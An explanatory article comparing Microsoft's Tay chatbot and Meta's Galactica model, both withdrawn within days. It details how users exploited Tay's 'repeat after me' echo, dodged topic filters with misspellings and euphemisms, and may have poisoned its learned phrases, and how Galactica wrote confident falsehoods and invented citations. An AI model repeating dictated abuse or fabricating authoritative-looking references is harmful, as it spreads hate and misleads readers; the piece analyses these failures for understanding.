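# Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica: two public AI launches withdrawn within days

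## What were Tay and Galactica, and how long were they online?

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took offline about 16 hours later, after users led it to post racist and abusive messages. Galactica was a language model, trained mostly on research papers, that could write scientific-looking text on request. Meta opened a public web page for Galactica on 15 November 2022 and closed it on 17 November, after users showed that the model could write false statements in the style of a scientific article.

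Tay made jokes for young people, and Galactica, launched more than six years later, wrote about proteins and equations. Commentators link them because in each case a large company invited anyone to try an experimental system and shut off access within days. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* linked the two within weeks of Galactica's launch.

Tay and Galactica raise two questions. The first is whether their failures were exposed mostly by an adversarial public, meaning users who try, from whatever motive, to make a released system fail where others can see it, or by ordinary curiosity and expert checking. The second is how far a company can undo such a launch. Withdrawal, in which the developer ends public access, can take minutes, but the launch's reversibility, meaning how far withdrawal restores the earlier situation, is harder to establish.

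### Tay

Microsoft's Technology and Research group and its Bing division built Tay. The project's website, which Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quoted, presented the chatbot as both entertainment and research on "conversational understanding". Microsoft aimed Tay at Americans aged 18 to 24, the group it regarded as the main users of mobile chat services.

People could talk to Tay on Twitter and on the messaging apps GroupMe and Kik, as Vanian (2016) reported on launch day in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*. Tay replied in the slang of its target age group, often with a joke, and could caption photos that users sent. On Twitter, anyone could read these exchanges and join in.

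Microsoft disclosed little about how Tay worked. The website mentioned anonymised public data, unspecified AI methods and material from an editorial staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft advertised that Tay would get "smarter" the more people chatted with it, and that it would record conversations to adapt its speech to each person. Vanian noted that the company gave no detail on the techniques involved. As a result, outsiders are still unsure how much of the later abuse Tay had learned and how much users had dictated by telling it to repeat their words.

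Tay was inspired by XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft had released in China in 2014. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites a *New York Times* report that millions of young Chinese exchanged messages with XiaoIce every day and often turned to it after a break-up or the loss of a job. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft's public account of the episode, its head of research, Peter Lee, put the number of users at some 40 million. Vanian reported 15 million, but only for the social network Weibo, which may explain the difference. By either count, Microsoft had run a similar chatbot at very large scale for more than a year, apparently without a comparable scandal.

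Lee described Tay as a first attempt to find out whether a chatbot that had charmed users in China would do as well in a very different culture. Microsoft had tried Tay out on smaller groups and expected it to improve with more interaction, so it released the chatbot on Twitter, where it could reach many more people. Lee gave this account in an apology two days after the launch, but Tay's website had already listed research and learning from conversation among the chatbot's purposes on launch day.

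The launch and the shutdown took three calendar days, including the apology:

- Wednesday 23 March 2016: Tay's account posts its first tweet, a greeting to the world, and Microsoft opens the chatbot on all three services. Within hours, by the account in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay is parroting racially and politically charged messages and then generating its own.
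- Thursday 24 March: Tay's account signs off with a tweet about needing sleep. Microsoft takes the chatbot offline, and many of the offensive tweets disappear from the account.
- Friday 25 March: Lee apologises on Microsoft's blog and confirms that Tay is offline. Apart from switching it on by accident the following week, Microsoft has not brought it back.

Tay is usually estimated to have been online for 16 hours before its suspension. In that time it tweeted more than 96,000 times, or about 100 times a minute. Accounts that mention 24 hours give it as an upper limit. Snopes wrote that the whole affair took less than 24 hours, and Microsoft said the attack on Tay occurred within the first 24 hours after it came online.

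### How a language model writes

Galactica was a large language model, a kind of program that came into wide use only after Tay. Given a stretch of text, such a model estimates which token is likely to come next. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single symbol. During training, a computer has the model predict each token in a huge collection of text from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the computer slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to raise the probability it gives to the tokens that actually came next. The Conversation compared the process to a word-guessing game in which the player repeatedly fills in a blank.

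To write, the program makes the same prediction repeatedly. Galactica took in up to 2,048 tokens of the text so far and assigned a probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The software picked one, usually one of the most likely, added it to the end of the text and started again. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), who introduced the model in *Galactica*, tested it on well-known equations. They typed an opening such as "The formula for Bessel's differential equation is:" and checked whether the model continued with the right formula.

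This procedure doesn't look up or check answers. Some systems search a collection of documents before they write, but Taylor and colleagues left that out to see how well the model could do with its weights alone. The same process therefore produces both correct and incorrect formulas, which can look equally polished. Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense* repeated a remark by Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, who likened Galactica to a game in which a person types half a sentence and lets autocomplete finish the story.

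Galactica was a base model, meaning it had not had the second round of training that developers often use to make a model follow instructions or refuse certain requests. However, Taylor and colleagues had mixed a small share of sample questions and tasks into its main training text.

### Galactica

Papers with Code, a group at Meta AI known for a website that links machine-learning papers to their software, built Galactica to address information overload. Taylor and colleagues reported that in May 2022 researchers submitted an average of 516 papers a day to a single preprint server, arXiv. A search engine can point a reader to those papers or to reference works such as Wikipedia, but the people who write the reference works cannot keep up. The team proposed that a language model could absorb the literature into its weights and then generate summaries, reviews and encyclopedia entries. It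 hoped this would become the next interface between people and scientific knowledge.

Taylor and colleagues also had a narrower research question. Developers usually train language models on vast amounts of largely unfiltered text from the open internet, and the team wanted to know whether a smaller, carefully chosen collection could produce a working model. Their corpus contained 106 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion or more for some general models of the time. About 48 million papers supplied 83 percent of it, and most of the rest was computer code, reference material and scientific databases. General web pages made up about one percent. Because the corpus was small, the team trained the model on it more than four times over, and found that its predictions kept improving with the repetition.

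Galactica was a family of five models, with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 30 billion and 120 billion parameters (here, the model's weights). *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, a study of the episode by Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025), counts six models, but Taylor and colleagues list five.

Visitors to Galactica's public web page could ask for an encyclopedia entry, a literature review or a research paper on nearly any subject, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems*. The Decoder's *Galactica is an open source language model for scientific progress*, written around the launch, showed that the model could also explain a technical term in a short paragraph with references, or suggest a paper to a user who described its contents.

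Galactica's team put a marker before and after every reference in the training text, so a user could write a sentence, add the opening marker and have the model fill in a title and an author. The model generated these references token by token, like any other text, so it could also produce references to papers that did not exist. Taylor and colleagues reported that Galactica had recommended missing citations for their own paper and had helped write its abstract and conclusion.

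People disputed whether Meta was offering a tool or an experiment. Gizmodo reported after the withdrawal that a Meta spokesperson had called Galactica short-term exploratory research with "no product plans". A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that the company had never meant it as a product and had given it a low-key release. The paper partly supports her account, since much of it deals with the effects of a curated corpus. But Meta had advertised a list of finished services, from summarising literature to solving mathematical problems. It had also encouraged everyone to try the demo, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*.

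### The demo and the weights

Meta released Galactica in two forms at once. The first was a demo, a public web page where anyone could type a request while the model ran on the developer's computers. Users of a demo need only a browser, and the developer can change, filter or switch it off for everyone at the same time.

Meta also released the weights. On launch day, the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases posted a notice, *Galactica*, that described downloadable weights for several model sizes and gave instructions for running them on one's own hardware. Anyone with a copy can use the model without Meta's computers, and Meta cannot turn that copy off. The practical obstacle to running the models is their size. At two bytes per weight, the smallest takes up about a quarter of a gigabyte, which a laptop can handle, and the largest about 240 gigabytes. Taylor and colleagues chose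 that maximum size so the model would run on a single server with Nvidia's A100 chips, which is within reach of a well-equipped laboratory.

The team called Galactica open source, but its licence ruled out commercial use. Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* reproduces the model card, the description that accompanies the weights. In it, the team named researchers as the main intended users and developers of scientific tools as a further group. The team also cautioned against putting the model into production without safeguards, because language models can hallucinate, or present false statements or invented sources as fact. Microsoft released neither Tay's software nor any comparable files, and users could reach Tay only through messaging services.

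For Galactica the sequence was this:

- Tuesday 15 November 2022: Papers with Code and Meta AI announce the model, open the demo and offer the weights for download. Within hours, as Gizmodo reported, users are pointing out racist and inaccurate articles.
- Wednesday 16 November: the demo stays open while scientists and other users go on posting examples of its output and arguing about them.
- Thursday 17 November: Papers with Code announces on Twitter that it has "paused the demo for now". It adds that the models remain available to researchers who want to study the work or reproduce the results. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reprints the notice in full.

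Reports disagree on whether the Galactica demo was withdrawn after two days or three. Gizmodo and an open letter to AI practitioners, *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, both put the pause two days after the launch, while VentureBeat and Silicon UK gave three days. The dates themselves, 15 and 17 November, are undisputed. They are two days apart, but the demo was online for some part of three calendar dates. Going by the dates alone, it ran for more than 24 hours and less than 72. Counting calendar dates would give Tay two days, although it was online for well under 24 hours.

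These counts refer only to the Galactica demo. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, still offers Galactica's weights for download.

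## How did users get Tay to post abuse?

Users got Tay to post abuse in three ways. They dictated it by writing "repeat after me", which made Tay publish their next message as its own. They asked questions that Tay answered offensively without being told what to say. They also sent pictures for Tay to caption. Dictation seems to have produced most of the worst posts, and it could work without Tay learning anything from anyone.

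This conflicts with the usual story, in which Twitter users taught Tay to be racist. If users mostly dictated the posts, Microsoft had shipped a fairly ordinary software fault, which a tester might have found by typing "repeat after me". If Tay learned from what people told it, the fault lay in the design Microsoft had advertised, and removing one command would not have been enough.

### "Repeat after me"

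Davi Ottenheimer, a security writer, set out the exchange in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016):

1. A user tells Tay to "repeat after me".
2. Tay replies that it will do its best.
3. The user sends an offensive sentence.
4. Tay posts the same sentence from its own account.

The user then took a screenshot of the last step. Anyone who saw only the screenshot would think Tay had come up with the sentence, although the full Twitter thread showed who had written it.

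A program can repeat a user's message on request without any memory beyond the current exchange. It only has to recognise the request and copy out the next message. A screenshot of the reply therefore doesn't show whether Tay kept the text afterwards.

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, used his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), to reconstruct how the phrase "repeat after me" spread. At 11:00 on launch day, someone opened a thread about Tay on a 4chan message board known for trolling. For almost six hours the board's users sent Tay abuse more or less at random, and Thomas found no sign that this had corrupted the chatbot. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the phrase. Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on the board, with an example showing that it worked.

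It is harder to say how much of the abuse came from dictation. Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that dictation was almost always the cause, but he described the examples he posted as a small, non-random sample. Reporters who looked at the account were more cautious. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), which drew on a search of Tay's timeline, attributed "many" of the nastiest tweets to copying. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reached much the same view, and added that Tay seemed able to repeat "pretty much anything". Neither article gave a count, so it is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that most of the worst tweets were dictated.

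### Answers that nobody dictated

Tay also posted some offensive messages without such a request. In the best-known case, recounted in New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay replied "It was made up" with an emoji of clapping hands. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay wrote a nonsensical sentence that connected him with Hitler. Tay also sent a crude remark about sexual violence to an MIT Technology Review reporter who had done little more than tweet doubts that it could summarise an encyclopedia entry.

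Tay may have picked these ideas up from the trolls. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, said the system recorded users' words, sliced them up and reassembled them. He thought "learning" was too grand a word for this. A post from the time on Ftrain, a technology writer's site, similarly described Tay as copying pieces of what people typed into a database of stock phrases and later repeating them to others. Both accounts are plausible, but they come from outsiders.

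Microsoft had also given Tay public data and comedians' material before launch, and a program that recombines such text can produce something vile without a user provoking it. Thomas interpreted the Gervais answer this way, suggesting that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have used the same sentence pattern with Jesus in place of Hitler. The Holocaust answer could have a similar origin, since "it was made up" is a plausible reply to a question about whether almost any rumoured event took place. A user may instead have given Tay that claim earlier, and the published exchange doesn't show which happened.

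Tay's answers were also inconsistent. The Verge found that, within 15 hours, it had both called feminism a cult and said it loved feminism. It also gave both admiring and insulting replies about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, without being asked to repeat either. This mixture looks like the output of a program drawing on stored phrases from people who disagreed with each other. If abuse had steadily shifted Tay's output toward one set of opinions, its answers should have drifted in one direction.

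Microsoft advertised that Tay would adapt to each person it talked to, and one of its developers described the same kind of adaptation to BuzzFeed in a remark quoted by Walker (2016). If that was all Tay did, a user who swore at it would get a bot that swore back, but other users would be unaffected. For abuse to spread from trolls to strangers, Tay had to put what it took from one conversation into a common store and use it in others. Hammond and Ftrain both assume a common store in their descriptions, but the developer's remark doesn't settle whether there was one.

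Microsoft had a reason to want live material from its users. According to a press report archived in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, a chatbot meant to discuss the weather or current events can't rely on a fixed body of text and has to draw on what people are saying that day. This also exposes the chatbot to anything else people say, including abuse.

One person may be enough to make a chatbot produce racist remarks. Thomas reproduced a comment from an anonymous developer whose own chatbot began making them a day or two after he switched it on. The developer checked his logs and traced the change to a single hostile user. Months later the bot had improved but still made occasional racist remarks. The story is unverified and concerns a different program, but it shows why Thomas, who blamed the echo for Tay's worst posts, still accepted that persistent trolling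 can corrupt a chatbot.

### Captions

Users could also get Tay to post something offensive by sending it a picture, without having it repeat their words or learn from them. Tay could add a joke or a compliment to a photograph the user chose. If a program captioned a dictator's photograph with a compliment that would be harmless under a picture of someone's brother, it would appear to praise the dictator. A filter that checked only words would pass the caption in both cases. To block it under the dictator's picture, the software would have to recognise him and know why praising him was offensive. Microsoft did not publish how Tay's captioning worked or what checks it ran on the images.

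### Filters, user studies and stress tests

Microsoft had built defences into Tay before releasing it. In the apology, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), Peter Lee wrote that his team had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", run extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. He wrote that the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience", which is a slightly different aim from finding out what a hostile person could do with it. Tay's website also described its public data as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered", but cleaning the data before launch couldn't filter what users typed afterwards.

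Outsiders could see some of Tay's filtering. Ars Technica observed that Tay gave safe, canned answers on certain sensitive subjects, including Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police had killed in 2014. A person writes canned answers in advance, and when the software recognises a listed subject, it sends one instead of composing its own.

Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video-game industry, became another such subject, possibly partway through the day. The Washington Post found a tweet in which Tay seemed to go along with a user who supported the campaign, followed by a series of almost identical replies condemning it. The newspaper took the change as a sign that Tay's staff had stepped in. Thomas attributed the replies to a fixed rule against trolling. Both could be right, because staff could have added the rule after the trouble started.

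The new replies did not protect the people Gamergate had targeted. Zoë Quinn, a game developer and one of its main targets, posted a screenshot of Tay tweeting an insult at her after another user had prompted it to. A rule about Gamergate as a subject would not stop an insult that didn't mention Gamergate.

A list of blocked topics is a poor way to control a program that repeats what users type, because the users choose the words. Topic filters are designed for programs that choose what to say themselves and are likely to go wrong on certain subjects. If the list contains a certain word, a user can misspell it, use a euphemism or write a cruel sentence made entirely of ordinary words. Each attempt took a few seconds, and Tay's reply showed at once whether it had got through. The developers had to anticipate every such sentence.

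A dictated sentence may also bypass the topic filter if a program checks for commands before it checks for sensitive topics. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether Tay worked in this order. Running every outgoing tweet through the filter would close that gap, but the filter would still miss sentences its developers had not foreseen. Removing the echo feature would have been simpler and would have affected Tay's conversations very little, since people rarely ask a conversation partner to repeat things word for word.

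Critics proposed other repairs within days. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst, thought Tay should have refused to respond to certain words, such as "genocide", or answered them with a canned remark. Hammond listed this among the obvious ideas, along with stopping Tay from learning from a single user, keeping newly acquired material out of its public tweets, and having a person moderate its posts. He argued that none of these addressed the underlying problem, which was that Tay "had no idea what it was saying". He proposed giving the software just enough knowledge to recognise when someone was trying to manipulate it. It could then call the user out, and name the source of any newly acquired "fact" it repeated in public. That would at least have made it less rewarding to dictate posts to Tay, because screenshots would have shown the name of the user responsible.

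Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute, which would have made human moderation difficult. A moderator who spent ten seconds on each tweet could check six a minute, so Microsoft would have needed about 17 people reading without a break, and more at busy times or if they also read the conversation each tweet answered. Checking every tweet before it went out was unrealistic for a chatbot that was supposed to reply at once. Checking a sample wouldn't have helped much either, because a screenshot of one vile tweet was enough for a headline. If only one in a thousand of Tay's roughly 96,000 tweets had been vile, there would still have been 96 of them.

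### Data poisoning

Security researchers usually classify Tay as a case of data poisoning, which means corrupting a system by adding bad material to the data it learns from. Textbooks use Tay as a standard example, as eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?* does. The attacker does harm through the data while the software runs as its developers intended, unlike in an ordinary break-in, where the attacker changes the software itself.

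Microsoft never published Tay's design, so this example is invented. Suppose a chatbot stores the phrases users send it on each topic and answers by picking one at random. If it has 50 messages on one topic from ordinary users and 450 from a coordinated campaign, the campaign's share is 450 / (50 + 450) = 0.9. Nine in ten of the bot's replies on that topic would then come from the campaign, including replies to people who have never heard of the campaign.

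The campaign only has to outnumber the users who talk to the bot about the same topic. On a topic with 5,000 ordinary messages, the same 450 campaign messages would supply about 8 percent of the replies. Even then, a user who asked ten times would have a better than even chance of seeing at least one reply from the campaign. Even if a filter caught four out of five campaign messages on the first topic, the remaining 90 would outnumber the 50 ordinary ones and supply almost two thirds of the replies.

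MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, classifies the Tay case as poisoning in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry bears the title "Tay Poisoning". MITRE lists it as a real incident, which sets it apart from the many entries that record researchers' exercises, and breaks it into four steps:

1. The attackers reach the system, simply by sending Tay messages on Twitter.
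2. They exploit a feedback loop, because Tay uses its conversations with Twitter users as training data.
3. They poison that data with racist and offensive language, using the "repeat after me" function to do it.
4. The system's integrity erodes, and Tay begins to use such language unprompted with innocent users.

The third step links dictation to poisoning, but either can happen without the other. A dictated tweet does its damage at once. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* defines poisoning as an attacker planting a weakness in the data that something activates later. For dictation to count as poisoning, Tay must have stored the dictated sentences and reused them with other people.

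Thomas had made this claim in the first version of his post. He then searched for dictated text that later appeared in Tay's own replies, found none, and withdrew the claim in an update. His search was informal, and Microsoft was deleting tweets at the time, so he could have missed examples. MITRE's entry doesn't give one either. It lists Microsoft as the reporter of the incident, which makes it somewhat more credible, but its references are Microsoft's apology, a magazine article and two incident databases, none of which is a technical investigation.

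An earlier version of the entry, preserved in a copy of the project's *Case Studies Page*, describes the feedback loop and the poisoned training data but doesn't mention "repeat after me". It seems that feature was added to the catalogue later, to explain how the data was poisoned. The older wording claims less and fits the public evidence better, though it also assumes that users' messages changed what Tay said to others.

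### Did Microsoft build the echo in?

Thomas believed that a programmer had added the echo feature to Tay. He argued that a request to repeat something is a command, and that software that makes small talk isn't suited to carrying out commands. He guessed that developers had used the feature for testing and forgotten to remove it, which would make Tay's failure one of quality control.

A reader's comment then led Thomas to ALICE, a free chatbot program whose written rules each pair a phrase with a reply. Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) showed that a public set of ALICE rules from 2001 included entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this". From this he inferred that Tay used ALICE or something like it. The match is looser than his title suggests, because "repeat this" did return the user's words but "repeat after me" produced a refusal to play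 word games. The rules show that chatbot authors had long known about such requests, but they don't establish that Microsoft had copied anyone's code. Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's software and might be wrong.

Later accounts tend to treat the echo as a built-in feature. MITRE calls it a "function", and the IEEE Spectrum article that MITRE cites describes it as built into Tay. Ars Technica's report at the time left open whether it was a built-in feature or a behaviour Tay had acquired. A programmed rule seems more likely, because a rule can easily copy any sentence exactly, which is hard for a program that can only recombine phrases it has already stored. But this is an inference from how Tay behaved, and no one with access to the code has confirmed it.

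Microsoft explained the abuse in different ways. Ingram (2016) reported that on Thursday the company called Tay a machine learning project and said that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns". The same day, a spokesperson told eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". By Friday Microsoft was blaming a "vulnerability", and Lee admitted to a "critical oversight for this specific attack". The first statement suggests that Tay learned from users, while the other two would fit an echo feature that someone forgot to remove. Lee did not say what his team had overlooked, and Microsoft has published no technical account since. Tay's logs would probably settle whether users poisoned its learning, since they would show whether Tay ever reused a sentence dictated by one user in a reply to another.

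## Why did Galactica write convincing falsehoods, and what had Meta tested?

Galactica wrote convincing falsehoods because Meta had trained it to continue scientific documents, and a false document can be written in much the same style as a true one. Before the launch, Meta tested how well the model recalled facts and references, and ran standard checks for stereotypes, toxic language and common misconceptions. None of these tests measured how often the articles it wrote for users would be false.

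Galactica could not have learned its errors from users, as Tay may have, because Meta finished training the model before it opened the demo. The team hoped to use visitors' queries in a later round of training, according to remarks by Ross Taylor, the paper's lead author, that Willison (2023), a software developer, reproduced on his blog.

### From a title to an article

In a collection of research papers, almost every title comes just before an article on the subject it names. Journals don't print a title and then explain that the subject doesn't exist. A model trained to predict such text therefore gives a high probability to an abstract after any title, and to an introduction after any abstract, largely regardless of whether the title makes sense.

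When the title of a paper on a food or supplement credits it with health benefits, the next sentences tend to mention growing interest in the substance, then a group of volunteers, then an improvement in some measurement. The same sentences remain likely if the substance is crushed glass. For Galactica to write an objection instead, its training text would have had to contain many such titles followed by objections, and researchers rarely write papers like that.

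One user got Galactica to write about "The benefits of eating crushed glass". Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) described the result as a wiki entry on a fictional research paper with that title, while Gizmodo called it a fake study. MIT Technology Review reported that the demo wrote encyclopedia articles on the history of bears in space as readily as on protein complexes or the speed of light. *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, quoted that report at length.

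Galactica's output depended heavily on the form of the user's text. Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, recalled that a plain request for a poem about a sad goldfish failed, but Galactica did well when the user formatted the request as a heading. Taylor agreed. His team had converted all the training documents to a common format with marked headings, so a typed heading looked like the start of a document. He added that many demo visitors had used this trick maliciously to get articles, though he had enjoyed some of the jokes.

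Galactica's errors were harder to see in ordinary articles than in one about space bears, which anyone can recognise as nonsense. Ars Technica reported that it gave wrong dates and animal names that only a reader with deep knowledge of the subject would catch. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked it about things he knew and wrote that every answer was wrong or biased but "sounded right and authoritative". Researchers writing in The Conversation also asked about their own fields, and found that Galactica used the right technical vocabulary but mixed up the details of related algorithms.

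A CNET reporter had a similar result with lecture notes on bone biology, and wrote in *Meta trained AI on 48M science papers* (2022) that following them would have meant failing a science degree. All these testers tried a handful of subjects and published what struck them, so we can't estimate an error rate from their reports. But they worked independently, in different fields, and each found errors quickly.

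Galactica probably got the style right and the details wrong because the style recurs far more often in the training text than any one detail does. Many papers claim that a new method outperforms earlier ones, while only a few may give the date of a particular experiment. Two related algorithms also appear in nearly identical sentences, so a detail of one is a likely continuation in a sentence about the other. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their paper, writing that models which store information in their weights may blend it together.

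The team had hoped that a carefully chosen corpus would help. Such a corpus can keep a model from repeating false claims from the open internet, but it can't stop the model from combining true statements into a false one. Suppose an error-free corpus contains the statements that drug A lowers blood pressure and that drug B lowers cholesterol. A model trained on it may still write that drug A lowers cholesterol.

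Galactica's accuracy varied widely by subject in the team's own tests. When Taylor and colleagues tested the largest Galactica model on 434 formulas, it got 68.2 percent right, against 49.0 percent for GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI. Galactica scored 83.5 percent in mathematics but 36.4 percent in economics. It also beat GPT-3 on two other tasks but got most of the answers wrong. It was right 43.1 percent of the time when asked for the products of chemical reactions, and 29.4 percent of the time when asked to assign minerals to groups.

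Errors are most likely on topics with little published literature. Taylor made this point to Lambert, who had been asking language models for six to twelve months about a recent training method called DPO. None of the models without internet access had explained it correctly. This is an anecdote about models from around 2024, but the reason Taylor gave also applies to Galactica. New findings appear in few documents, so a model has little text to learn them from, yet they are what a researcher short of time most wants summarised.

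Galactica's scientific style also made its errors sound certain. The Conversation noted that published papers lean towards positive results and confident conclusions. A model that imitates them will state a wrong answer as firmly as a right one, because the doubts in its training text reflect what human authors were unsure of, not gaps in the model's knowledge.

Galactica also sometimes contradicted itself. CNET reported that when a user asked whether vaccines cause autism, it answered no, then yes, then no again within a few sentences. (Vaccines do not cause autism.) This probably happened because "yes" and "no" are both common continuations of phrases such as "the answer is", and the software picks again each time the phrase comes up. The earlier sentences affect the probabilities but don't rule out a contradiction.

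The same article reported that Galactica had denied that one plus two equals three. Taylor and colleagues had written that arithmetic is arguably a poor use of a neural network. They had trained the model to write short programs for difficult sums, which an ordinary computer could run, but they left that feature off in their experiments. On a multiple-choice test of elementary mathematics, where guessing would score 25 percent, the largest model scored 38.1 percent, or 54.2 percent when a special marker prompted it to write out its working first.

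### Invented references

Galactica's references failed in much the same way as its articles. After the marker that opened a reference, the model supplied a title and an author's surname. Paper titles have a recognisable style too, and certain surnames appear often in any field. The model could therefore combine a plausible title with the name of a real researcher in the field.

Reports from the time agree that Galactica invented references. MIT Technology Review wrote that users had found made-up papers, some attributed to real authors. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* described citations that named real authors but led to papers and software pages that did not exist. A real name makes an invented reference harder to dismiss, because a reader who knows the researcher's work may assume they missed the paper.

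Taylor and colleagues tried identifying each paper either by its title or by a code of letters and numbers. Titles led to more correct references, but they also made the smaller models more likely to invent references. The team chose titles and reported the trade-off.

It then tested how often the model named the right paper, using three sets of questions:

- The first contained 644 machine-learning concepts, each paired with the paper that introduced it. The model received a sentence such as "In this paper we use ResNet method", followed by the opening marker, and had to supply the reference.
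- The second contained 110 concepts from other fields, such as genetics and physics, and worked in the same way.
- The third contained 1,869 passages from papers that the team had kept out of training. Each passage stopped where its author had cited something, and the model had to name the work cited.

For comparison, the team gave the same questions to search systems. One was a keyword search over titles, abstracts and snippets of text. The others turned each paper and query into a list of numbers and looked for the closest match. The team had trained one of these on 10 million examples of passages and the papers they cite.

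| Test set | Questions | Smallest Galactica model | Largest Galactica model | Best search system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning concepts | 644 | 7.0% | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| Concepts from other fields | 110 | 6.4% | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| Citations in context | 1,869 | 7.1% | 36.6% | 8.2% |

These results were impressive as research in 2022, because a model with no access to a library named the right paper more often than systems that could search one. The score for other fields is the least certain, since a sample of 110 leaves a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points.

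For someone writing a paper, the scores were much less encouraging. A literature review may contain dozens of references, and a single invented one can discredit it. If each reference independently has a 51.9 percent chance of being right, the probability that ten are all right is about 0.1 percent. At 69.1 percent it is about 2.5 percent. The chances aren't actually independent, because a model that correctly cites one famous paper on a subject can probably cite others. The real probability would therefore be higher than these figures for ten references on a popular subject, and lower for ten on an obscure one.

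The first two sets were probably easier than everyday use, because they covered concepts prominent enough for the team to identify the paper that introduced them. Most references in a scientific article are to less famous work. The third set is closer to what a scientist does when writing, and on that set the largest model predicted the reference the author had chosen little more than a third of the time.

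But Galactica could miss on these tests by citing a real paper. Several papers may suit the same sentence, and the third test accepted only the one that the author had cited. Taylor told Lambert that when Galactica had no specific paper to offer, it sometimes cited a general review of the subject, which would count as a miss even though a reader might find it useful. Galactica's 63.4 percent miss rate on the third test therefore doesn't measure how often it made up references.

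A search system can return an unsuitable paper, but only a real one from its index, whereas Galactica could name a paper that nobody had written. The accuracy score counts both errors equally. Someone who opens an unsuitable paper sees the mistake within a minute, but someone looking for a non-existent one may search several databases before giving up.

### The temperature setting

The demo may have cited less accurately than the model did in the paper's tests. Taylor told Lambert that the team had raised the demo's temperature to 0.7 to improve the text. The published transcript adds in brackets that this came "at the expense of citation accuracy". Taylor's word for the result was "hallucitate". He thought much of the trouble came from how his team had set up the demo, and that people had wrongly concluded that a language model could not produce references.

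Temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. The software raises each token's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. As the temperature approaches 0, the chance of picking the most likely token approaches 100%.

Suppose the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Software that always takes the most likely token will pick the first every time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 instead raises each probability to the power of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, which gives 0.372, 0.179 and 0.100. Dividing each by their sum, 0.651, gives the first token a 57 percent chance, the second 28 percent and the third 15 percent, so the software picks one of the two less likely tokens more than two times in five.

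In ordinary prose this does little harm and often helps. Several words may fit equally well, and always choosing the most likely one tends to make the text dull and repetitive. In the title of an existing paper, however, only one word is correct at each point. If the software picks a wrong word, that word stays in the text, and the model predicts the rest of the title to fit it.

Sampling would usually reproduce the titles of famous papers correctly. If a title has twelve tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 95 percent, with a single rival at 5 percent, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produces the whole title correctly about 84 percent of the time. If the probabilities at just three points in the title are instead those in the first example, the figure falls to about 19 percent, even if every other token is certain. Always choosing the most likely token would produce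 both titles correctly.

Taylor gave Lambert another example of how much the quality of Galactica's answers varied by chance. On a set of school mathematics problems, Galactica got about 48 percent right on one attempt. With 100 attempts at each problem, it produced at least one right answer for 98 percent of them. Taylor concluded that the model already had the knowledge to answer correctly but was unreliable. A visitor who asked only once had no way of telling whether the answer was one of the right ones.

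The temperature explains only part of the failure. Taylor's words imply that the team used a lower setting before the demo. If the published citation scores come from that setting, the largest model still missed almost half of the machine-learning concepts. A lower temperature also would not have prevented the article on crushed glass, because the most likely text after such a title is an article. The software could also have used a low temperature between the two reference markers and a higher one elsewhere, keeping the livelier prose without the extra risk to the references.

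### What the safety tests measured

Taylor and colleagues devoted a section of their paper to stereotypes, toxicity and misinformation, and concluded that Galactica was "significantly less biased and toxic than existing language models". The tests support that comparison fairly well, but they were poorly suited to predicting what would happen when the public started entering titles as prompts.

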